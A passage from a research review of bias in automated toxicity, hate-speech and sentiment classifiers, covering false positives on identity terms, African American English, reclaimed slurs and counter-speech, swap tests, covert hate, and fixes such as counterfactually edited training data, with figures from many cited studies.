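| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

In the first version, harmless sentences containing "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more than half the time. Yet subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for every term in the table. The model reliably scored abuse of gay people above praise of them, but it scored both too high.

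The added data moved most harmless sentences below the toxic ones, but a harmless sentence containing "gay" still nearly always scored higher than one about another group. Whether that matters depends on the threshold and on what a site does with the score. If the site deletes everything above the threshold, discussing gay people there becomes harder. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead check the highest-scoring comments first, and nothing appears before the check, harmless comments containing "gay" may be published sooner than others.

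The counts of identity terms don't explain every row. "Heterosexual" and "bisexual" were less common in toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall, but harmless sentences with those words also scored too high. This may be because Perspective's training data differed from the Wikipedia set, or because a neural network represents words used in similar contexts with similar numbers, so a link it learns between "homosexual" and toxicity can also raise the scores of similar words.

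### Real comments that name a group

Template sentences are short and blunt, and people rarely discuss gay marriage or immigration that way. Borkan and colleagues therefore released the data that became CivilComments, about 1.8 million comments rated for toxicity. Raters also marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them, so a comment about "same-sex marriage" counts as mentioning an identity even though it has no word from the list. Of all comments, 8.0% were toxic, compared with 28.4% of those mentioning homosexual people, 21.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 13.7% of those mentioning women.

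Both versions of Perspective did worse on these comments than on the templates, and largely the same groups had the worst results. In the first version, the scores of short harmless comments about homosexual people almost entirely overlapped with those of toxic comments. The later version separated them better. But results hardly changed for comments of all lengths together, or for groups such as Black and Asian people, for whom the developers had added no harmless examples. Adding examples seems to have helped only with the kinds of comments the developers added.

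Koh and colleagues turned this collection into CivilComments-WILDS, the version most researchers now use to test fixes. They split the data so that no article has comments in both the training and test sets. They also merged small identity categories. "LGBTQ" combines five of the original categories, and "other religions" includes Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist. The eight resulting groups overlap, so a comment like "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" counts towards both the Black and the LGBTQ group. Each group has at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless test comments, which makes the error rates reasonably precise.

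Standard training gave an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The lower figure may well reflect missed abuse, although people often cite the gap as evidence that classifiers flag harmless mentions. Koh and colleagues don't name the worst group for this model, but worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% when they gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight in training. Toxic comments are scarce in the data, so equal weighting makes a classifier flag more comments. If the worst group had been harmless comments, flagging more of them should have lowered its accuracy.

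They do give results by identity for a model trained with Group DRO to balance its losses on the two labels. These results show the false positives directly. The first column of figures comes from the test set, and the training set has similar proportions.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
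| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The classifier flags more of the harmless comments about a group when a larger share of the comments about that group are toxic. Only "male" and "other religions" break this order. Comments that mention White people also fit the pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on the group being a minority. The classifier also misses a smaller share of toxic comments about Black and White people than of those about Christians. This is what one would expect if naming a group simply raised or lowered a comment's score, whether or not the comment was toxic.

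Part of the pattern may have a more innocent explanation, since comments about some groups may be harder to classify. When a comment is ambiguous, a classifier would also be more accurate, on average, if it gave a higher toxicity score to a comment about a group that is more often the subject of toxic comments. Those higher scores would produce mistakes on a site where the same group attracts little abuse.

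*Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, November 2026) reports results for a logistic model that uses only the single words and two-word phrases in a comment and gives the two labels equal weight. Its accuracy was 44.0% on harmless comments that mention Black people, which looks worse than any result in the table, and 60.1% on those that mention Muslims. These results don't show how current language models perform, but they are a useful baseline. The word model wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless comments about Black people and 40% of those about Muslims, while the fine-tuned model in the table flagged 28% and 19%. The two studies trained their models differently, but the comparison suggests that reading words in context removes about half of the false positives.

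*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that skewed data causes the problem, because it changes the skew while keeping the language model fixed. Klein trained simple linear classifiers on the internal numbers of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which is similar to training only the classification layer. Half of the training comments were toxic, and Klein varied how many of the toxic ones mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. In the 90% setting, for example, 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones mentioned these groups. The table gives the results for Qwen. The last column is BPSN AUC, which Klein calls by a different name.

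| Toxic training comments that mention the groups | Best AUC on comments with the same skew | BPSN AUC of the best classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.35 to 0.41 |

As the skew grew, the usual test score improved but BPSN AUC fell sharply. In the last row, harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people scored above abuse of anyone else more often than below it. A developer who looked only at the usual test score, in the middle column, would have chosen the most skewed data. The 90% setting is extreme, with an odds ratio of 81 between mentioning the groups and toxicity, compared with 5.4 in the 70% setting. For the word "gay" in the Wikipedia data, the ratio was about 13.

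### Changing one name in a sentence

Error rates on real comments can't separate the effect of a group's name from that of everything else in the comment. A swap test does this by changing the name and keeping the rest. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give a striking example: a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. They measure the problem for a comment *x* by the average change in score over all its swapped versions *x′*:

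$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \left| f(x) - f(x') \right|$$

Swaps have been used for longer in sentiment analysis, where the differences have been much smaller. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used a competition in which 50 teams built systems to rate the emotions in tweets. They gave the teams 8,640 extra sentences to rate, without saying what the sentences were for. The sentences came from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking". The blank was filled with a phrase like "my mom" or "my dad", or with a first name common among either African Americans or European Americans.

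The systems scored each tweet from 0 to 1 on the intensity of an emotion or on how positive the tweet was. The table shows the number of systems whose scores differed significantly between the two versions.

| Scored quantity | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
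| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positive sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The gender results are mixed, but the race results are consistent. Most systems rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful, sadder and less positive.

The average differences were tiny, though, at most 0.03 for systems with a significant difference. The 29 systems that rated African American names as less positive did so by about 0.01. A change of that size alters a positive or negative label only when the score was already close to the threshold. With 1,584 comparisons per system for gender and 144 for race, even small differences can be statistically significant. Individual pairs, however, sometimes differed by as much as 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also note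 that real texts often contain several gendered words, whose effects may add up.

The labelled tweets probably caused little of the race difference. A simple baseline that learned only from the words in those tweets changed its scores by less than 0.002 when the names changed, while some of the competing systems changed theirs by up to 0.15. Many of the competing systems also used word vectors and emotion dictionaries built from other text, which are the more likely source of the difference. None of the systems was a fine-tuned BERT-style language model, so the exact figures don't apply to current classifiers.

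The survey *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) calls the sentences a good step but notes that they cover only gender and race. Klein has since shown how easily a sentiment classifier can pick up an irrelevant cue. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews, but Klein selected training reviews so that 90% of the negative ones and 10% of the positive ones contained them. Adding or removing a first-person word then moved the best Qwen classifiers' scores by 11% to 25% of the distance between the two classes, compared with at most 3% when the training data was balanced. A person's name could presumably become a cue in the same way if it appeared mostly in negative reviews.

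### When a different score may be right

Swap tests assume that both versions of a sentence deserve the same score, which isn't always true. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but hardly ever the second. Stereotypes cause the same problem, because a remark that repeats an old slander about one group may just be odd when it is about another. A classifier that scores both versions alike will either miss the insult or flag the harmless version.

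Klein's results suggest that this is common in real comments. Following the earlier studies, Klein replaced mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people in 762 comments with "Christian" or "straight", and replaced "Christian" with "Muslim" in 400 others. Two language models judged each pair, accepting a swap only if the toxicity stayed the same, the text still read well and nothing else important had changed. Both accepted 13% of the first set and 29% of the second. By contrast, they accepted 93% of edits that changed the gender of a surgeon or nurse in a biography. Changing "he" to "she" leaves an account of someone's career intact, but changing "gay" to "straight" in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes the story.

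The 13% overstates the difficulty. One of the judges, Qwen3-32B, was so strict that it rejected 56% of edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms. More importantly, a swap can change what a comment claims without changing whether it is toxic. The other judge, gpt-oss-120b, flagged major changes of meaning in 62% of the first set but rated the toxicity as unchanged in practically all of them. Qwen3-32B rated it as changed in 55%. On restaurant reviews that people had also labelled, gpt-oss-120b's labels matched the human ones more often, mainly because Qwen3-32B flagged changes that people had not. gpt-oss-120b is therefore the more credible judge, although agreement about food and service is weak evidence about toxicity, and no human has checked these identity swaps.

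In a test for false positives, the paired texts must have the same correct label. The two stories about the baker make different claims, but neither is rude to anyone, so a classifier that flags only the one about the gay couple has made a mistake. A small difference in their scores is harder to interpret, since readers may be more likely to quarrel over one version.

Garg and colleagues recommend testing mainly on comments that raters found harmless, because these usually stay harmless when the group changes, while a comment that is toxic only because of a stereotype about one group usually stops being toxic. Someone should still read the swapped versions, since a swap can make a harmless comment toxic, as when "That's so Canadian" becomes "That's so gay". Templates are also safe if the rest of the sentence determines the label, as in "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". Some swaps require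 more than one change. For example, "Christians go to church" should become "Jews go to temple", not "Jews go to church". It also helps to test a swap that should make no difference, as Klein did with "Christian" and "Protestant", to see how much the score moves when any name changes.

Even a valid swap test checks only whether a classifier treats groups consistently. A classifier that flagged every comment naming any group would pass, so developers also need to measure the false positive rate on real harmless comments about each group.

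## Errors on dialect, reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and hate without slurs

In African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the AAE version a toxicity score of 95% and the other 6%. A classifier that ignored every identity term could still make this mistake, because the sentence names no social group and the same word can be abusive or harmless depending on who says it.

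### Dialect

Sap and colleagues examined two Twitter datasets. The makers of the first, HSOL, began with about 1,000 terms from an online list of hate speech. Raters labelled 19,190 of its 24,783 tweets "offensive" and only 1,430 "hate speech". The other has 99,996 tweets, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "normal". Neither dataset records the dialect of the people tweeting, so the researchers estimated it with a model of word use built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data.

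The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in HSOL and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other dataset, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with "hate speech" in HSOL was −0.06, so those raters were treating AAE as rude, not as hateful. The researchers also recalculated the correlations for one word at a time, leaving out every tweet that contained it. The figures for "offensive" and "abusive" hardly changed, so no single word explains them.

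They then trained a pre-BERT neural classifier on each dataset. The table shows how often each classifier gave a label to tweets that should not have had it.

| Training data | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| HSOL | neither offensive nor hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second dataset | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset | normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

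The classifiers flagged acceptable tweets far more often when they were written in African American English (AAE) than in the English typical of white users, and they missed more of the unacceptable tweets in the latter.

Overall accuracy hides this. The HSOL classifier correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, and it looks better on AAE because most AAE tweets in the test were labeled "offensive". If it misclassified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets but only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, then non-offensive tweets made up at most 5.7/46.3, or about 12%, of the AAE tweets. The other 88% or more were labeled "offensive", so a classifier that gave every AAE tweet that label would have reached at least that accuracy. Some of this skew must come from the search terms and some from the raters, but the correlation doesn't show how much comes from each.

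On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the HSOL classifier rated AAE tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a third collection, where users had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

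The pattern extends beyond those two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all of the classifiers tended to flag AAE at substantially higher rates. Goyal and colleagues point out that even a classifier trained on expert labels in that study flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English.

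Raters were less likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend someone when they were told its dialect or its author's likely race. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and some were told that the author was probably Black. Workers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they were told the likely race. They said that the tweet offended them personally 26.9% of the time when they saw only the tweet and 18.0% when they were told the likely race. The smaller fall with dialect was not statistically significant.

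The experiment shows that labels can change while the text stays the same, but the cause is less clear. The extra instructions also stated, with examples, that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some workers may simply have followed the instructions. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have affected the answers.

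Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) compared raters' beliefs with their ratings of AAE, vulgar language and anti-Black posts. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on labels with this bias would learn to over-flag AAE and miss anti-Black language.

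More recently, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested unitary/toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The model is a freely available BERT fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition. Its average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. Its average "identity hate" score was 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for standard English, a ratio of about nine, though both numbers are small. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so most AAE tweets scored low and a minority with high scores pulled up the average.

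At every threshold between the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets. Ghimire calls this share a false positive rate, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but admits that some may not have been. A word-based model again assigned the dialect labels. Because the tweets are not translations of each other, they can differ in subject and swearing as well as grammar, and the "obscene" scores, 0.186 against 0.077, suggest that swearing accounts for part of the gap. The test therefore shows that users of AAE would lose more posts, but not that the model penalises AAE grammar itself.

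These errors have been studied less in sentiment tools than in toxicity classifiers. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) tested both on YouTube comments, tweets and interview transcripts. After controlling statistically for grammar and meaning, Resende found bias related to African American English (AAE) expressions in most of the methods.

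### Reclaimed words and friendly insults

Some groups have reclaimed the slurs aimed at them and use them among themselves with pride or affection. LGBTQ people also trade mock insults, which linguists describe as a way of coping with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. Perspective rated a considerable number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of the white nationalists.

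The study compares accounts rather than matching sentences. Someone can argue for racial separation in courteous prose, and since Perspective defines toxicity mostly as rudeness, a low score for that prose follows partly from that definition. Twitter may also have removed the white nationalists' worst tweets before anyone could score them. An account's average score doesn't show the false positive rate either, because people would have to decide which tweets were harmless to calculate it. The study is better evidence that the scores are a poor guide to who is spreading hatred than of how many harmless tweets a website would delete.

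HateCheck has a cleaner test, with 81 sentences in which the speaker clearly uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly or proud way. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on HSOL and another on the second dataset that Sap and colleagues studied. The HSOL model correctly classified 17 of the 19 sentences with the n-word and all 15 with "bitch", but misclassified all 47 with "queer" or one of two other anti-gay slurs. The other model misclassified all 19 sentences with the n-word but correctly classified 11 of the 15 with "queer".

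These nearly all-or-nothing results suggest that each model had learned a single label for each word. The training data also suggest this. Sap and colleagues found that two spellings of the n-word common in AAE were the strongest predictors of "hateful" in the second dataset, while in HSOL, homophobic slurs were among the words that predicted "hate speech".

Language models have the same problem, even though they can read more context. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems based on them, including GPT-4o and several built for moderation, on 300 posts that contain a slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. No system's agreement with the majority exceeded a Cohen's kappa of about 0.30 over all posts, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On posts with the n-word, nearly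 all systems scored below zero. Only two systems were more accurate than calling every post reclaimed, and only after the prompt defined reclaimed use.

That test makes the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because the community members assumed that the author of each post belonged to the group. A moderation system normally has no information about this, and a post that is friendly coming from a group member might be abuse coming from someone else.

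### Counter-speech and negation

People who object to hate speech often quote it. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and several complained that automated systems flag posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. HateCheck therefore includes such posts, along with ten other kinds of harmless text that resembles hate.

The researchers wrote each harmless sentence by changing a hateful one as little as possible. "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word, and "No Muslim deserves to die" shares most of its words with a call for Muslims to die. A classifier that relies on the shared words must get one sentence of each pair wrong. Five trained raters judged every sentence, and at least four chose the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences, so ambiguous sentences do not explain the failures below.

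The table gives the percentage of sentences that three systems classified correctly in late 2020.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | BERT trained on HSOL | BERT trained on the second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dislike, such as "I hate immigrants" | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Praise, such as "I love immigrants" | harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Hate with swear words | hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
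| Other swearing | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Slurs used as abuse | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |

On HateCheck, Perspective flagged 96% of the sentences that negate hate, almost the same share as of openly hateful ones. The two BERT models were right on 63.2% and 60.2% of all cases. Flagging everything would have scored higher, at 68.8%, because that share of HateCheck is hateful.

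Swearing is the exception. All three systems separated hateful from harmless swearing well, so they can judge a word by its context. Many tweets in HSOL contain swear words but are not labelled as hate speech. The dataset presumably has far fewer sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", and Röttger and colleagues expect that more training examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech would help.

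Results from other languages suggest that fine-tuning only partly corrects these errors. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies similar tests to Southeast Asian languages. Fine-tuning brought broad gains on open threats and swearing in Thai and Vietnamese, but smaller ones on counter-speech and negation. In five of the languages, scores on counter-speech rose after fine-tuning but often stayed below chance.

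Using a larger language model alone did not help at first. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three models given only a definition of hate speech. On counter-speech that quotes hate, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. On negated hate, Llama-3 was wrong 37% of the time and Flan-T5 22%, so negation was already much easier for these two models than quotation.

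By September 2026, most of these errors had gone. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models from Chinese developers on HateCheck. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. The 2020 figures work out at 56% and 57% for the two BERT models and 69% for Perspective. Of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, Perspective had classified 27 correctly, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the lowest scorer overall of the four newer models, classified 146 correctly. However, HateCheck has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its sentences during pretraining, and the sentences average only nine words. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good score rules out particular weaknesses without showing that a model is strong in general.

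In the remaining errors, MiniMax's explanations for flagging counter-speech identified the hateful words as a quotation but still cited them as the problem. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 13 sentences about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs.

Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, with sex listed as a protected characteristic, did not reliably close the gap. In 2020, the BERT model trained on HSOL also did worse on sentences about women, classifying 34.9% of them correctly, compared with about 69% to 74% for every other group.

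### Hate without slurs

Classifiers also make the opposite error, passing hateful posts because nothing in them looks abusive. One covertly toxic post expresses surprise that someone is studying engineering and adds, "I always picture them as men". A BERT model fine-tuned on CivilComments gave this post a toxicity score of 0.19, compared with 0.93 for "you are an idiot".

Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, looked for such posts in CivilComments itself. They selected comments that some raters, but no more than 40%, had called toxic. Raters had also noticed an attack on an identity in these comments, but Perspective had given them low scores. New raters were then asked to consider hidden meanings and which communities a comment might hurt. Of the new ratings, 38% were "covertly offensive" and 11% "overtly offensive".

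This suggests that the training labels are one cause of the errors. With the usual cut-off of 50%, every one of these comments is labelled harmless. Training on those labels pushes a classifier to give veiled insults a low score, even if it can recognise them. However, some of the 38% may be due to the new instructions, since people asked to look for hidden meanings will find more of them.

The model trained on ordinary toxicity labels was barely better than chance at picking out covertly toxic comments, with an AUC of 0.52. Training on the new labels as well raised it only to 0.59. The average score of the covertly toxic comments rose from 0.21 to 0.44, but the scores of harmless posts can rise too, as when a remark about next year's wrestling hall of fame went from 0.02 to 0.29. The gain was clearer on a separate set of posts with subtle insults, where the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. Even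 so, the improved model found only 18% of the covert insults at a threshold of 0.5. That set was bound to be hard because the researchers had limited it to posts with low toxicity scores.

Implicit Hate and ToxiGen are the two datasets most often used to test for this error. For Implicit Hate, raters sorted the extremist groups' tweets into open hate, implied hate (which includes stereotypes, irony and veiled threats) and neither. The language model GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen's statements by adding similar sentences to lists of examples about a group. For part of the dataset, a toxicity classifier steered GPT-3's wording so that the classifier would rate toxic statements as harmless and harmless ones as toxic.

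ToxiGen deliberately removes the usual clues. Its harmless statements name the same groups as its toxic ones, so an identity term doesn't reveal the label, and slurs are rare. A classifier that relies on those two clues has almost no other evidence to use, which is consistent with the 64% to 69% accuracy that the CivilComments model from BOSS reached on the two datasets. Collecting training data by keyword search makes the problem worse because it finds little veiled hate.

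HateCheck shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. It includes 140 sentences that degrade a group without an explicit insult, for instance by placing its members in a zoo. The BERT models caught 71.4% and 61.4% of these and Perspective caught 85.0%, 14 to 29 points below their results on open dislike. These sentences are short and blunt and still name the group, whereas real insinuation is often indirect and leaves the group unnamed. In the study by Nario and colleagues, raters most often attributed covert offensiveness to humour or to disguised spellings and code words.

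### What the text can settle

Negation and full quotation can be understood from the text alone. HateCheck's raters saw single sentences, with no author or thread, and agreed almost unanimously on what they meant. Current models' classifications mostly match the raters'. When a fine-tuned classifier flags "No Muslim deserves to die", it makes an error even though the sentence contains all the information needed to classify it correctly.

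Recognizing veiled hate often takes background knowledge, but not necessarily knowledge of the author. Anyone who knows the stereotype can see that the remark about engineers is insulting. Similarly, much of the trouble with dialect comes from not knowing the dialect. A reader who knows AAE can tell that "I saw his ass yesterday" is harmless whoever writes it, although Sap and colleagues conclude that text alone does not determine offensiveness. A classifier could learn to recognize such harmless uses from enough correctly labelled examples.

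Reclaimed slurs are different, because the same post can be a greeting from one person and an attack from another. Suppose that people post an identical sentence 100 times, 70 times to friends in their own group and 30 times as abuse by outsiders. A classifier that sees only the text must give all 100 the same score. If it passes them, it misses 30 attacks, and if it flags them, it silences 70 greetings. In general, for texts *x* and labels *y*, no classifier of text can be more accurate than

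$$\sum_x P(x)\, \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

In the example, this limit is 70%. A larger model or more data of the same kind can bring a classifier up to the limit but not past it. At best, such a model can give the sentence a score of 0.30, from which a moderator can see that the case is undecided.

Whether other posts are hateful depends on their target. "I have so much disdain for these women" is hate speech in HateCheck, but as a reply to a story about two burglars it could be about only those two people. The thread matters most for short replies. "Exactly, every last one of them" is harmless under a list of favourite songs but vicious under a demand to deport a minority. Röttger and colleagues left out posts that can't be judged without the conversation around them. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. HateCheck scores therefore don't measure how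 well a classifier handles these cases.

A website could give its classifier the comment that a post replies to, because it already stores that comment. Supplying the writer's identity is harder, because few sites record race or sexual orientation and many users would object if they did. Sap and colleagues gave their raters a guess at the dialect, based on the post's text. Such a guess can remind a person of something they had overlooked, but it gives a classifier only information that was already in the text.

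## Repairs to the data, the training and the input

Developers who find a shortcut can change the examples the classifier learns from, the weight each example has in training, or the text the finished classifier receives. The simplest change to the data is to add harmless comments that contain identity terms, as Dixon and colleagues did, but this mainly helps with the terms and kinds of comment that developers add. A more ambitious approach is to edit existing examples just enough to flip the correct label.

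### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and negative ones into positive ones. They drew 2,500 reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, leaving out the longest fifth. Two workers edited each review. The edited text had to fit the new label and stay coherent, and workers could not make unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" in a remark about a sports scene and raised the rating from three stars out of ten to eight. Another put "thriller-drama" in quotation marks to make the praise sarcastic. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers checked every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one version of each review.

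The method, called counterfactual augmentation, trains a classifier on the original and edited reviews together. Any word that the editors leave alone then occurs equally often under both labels. Suppose "horror" appears in 60 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. In a model with only that word, its weight towards "negative" is ln(60/20), or about 1.1. If the editors reverse the sentiment of all 80 reviews and leave the word in place, the combined set has 80 negative and 80 positive reviews containing it, and the weight falls to zero. In the researchers' linear models, words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting sentiment.

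The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that here used only word frequencies.

| Training reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| 1,700 edited | 80.4 | 90.8 | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
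| 3,400 original | 90.2 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 54.3 |
| 19,000 original | 93.2 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 93.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 76.2 |

The SVM trained on 1,700 original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones, while BERT lost only about five points. Pretraining had apparently protected BERT from most of this drop, which fits UNMASK's finding that BERT didn't depend on particular words in these reviews. Adding the edited reviews to the 19,000 originals in the training set still raised BERT's accuracy on edited reviews by 5.6 points, without lowering it on unedited ones.

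Some of that gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since a BERT model trained to tell edited reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test. Training on the half-edited set instead of 3,400 originals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The edited data helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and these three sources.

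These comparisons use equal numbers of reviews, but ordinary reviews cost almost nothing. The tests on new sources left out the model trained on 19,000 originals, so it is unclear how much someone with plenty of ordinary reviews would gain by paying editors.

### Where edited examples fall short

Edited data has had mixed results on other tasks. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace this to features that the editors leave unchanged. If an editor changes "I hated the slow pacing" to "I loved the slow pacing", "slow pacing" appears under both labels. The model learns to ignore the phrase, even though it is a complaint in most reviews. Augmentation therefore weakens useful clues that nobody edited as well as shortcuts.

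They tested this on pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them edited in a single way. Compared with training on ordinary examples, training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other examples with inserted words from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on examples that differed by a negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. With the size of the training set fixed, a greater variety of edits improved accuracy on MNLI, a dataset new to the model, so a thousand more edits of the same kind would add little. The experiment didn't include sentiment, but film reviewers also express opinions in more ways than editors are likely to change.

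Automation can reduce the work of editing by hand. *CORE* (2022) trains a search program on the human edits of the IMDb reviews, then uses it to search sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews for material for new edits. Swapping words from a fixed list is simpler, but *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that an incomplete list can create new misleading correlations.

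The choice of which words to edit matters even more for abuse detection. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, fine-tuned BERT with and without edited examples to detect hate speech and sexism, then tested the resulting models on tweets that mention an identity and on HateCheck. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Test | Training data | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
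|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets with identity terms | original | 36 | 44 |
| Hate speech, tweets with identity terms | original and edited | 43 | 24 |
| Sexism, tweets with gendered words | original | 16 | 64 |
| Sexism, tweets with gendered words | original and edited | 37 | 33 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | original | 24 | 35 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | original and edited | 8 | 13 |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | original | 32 | 57 |
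| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | original and edited | 49 | 41 |

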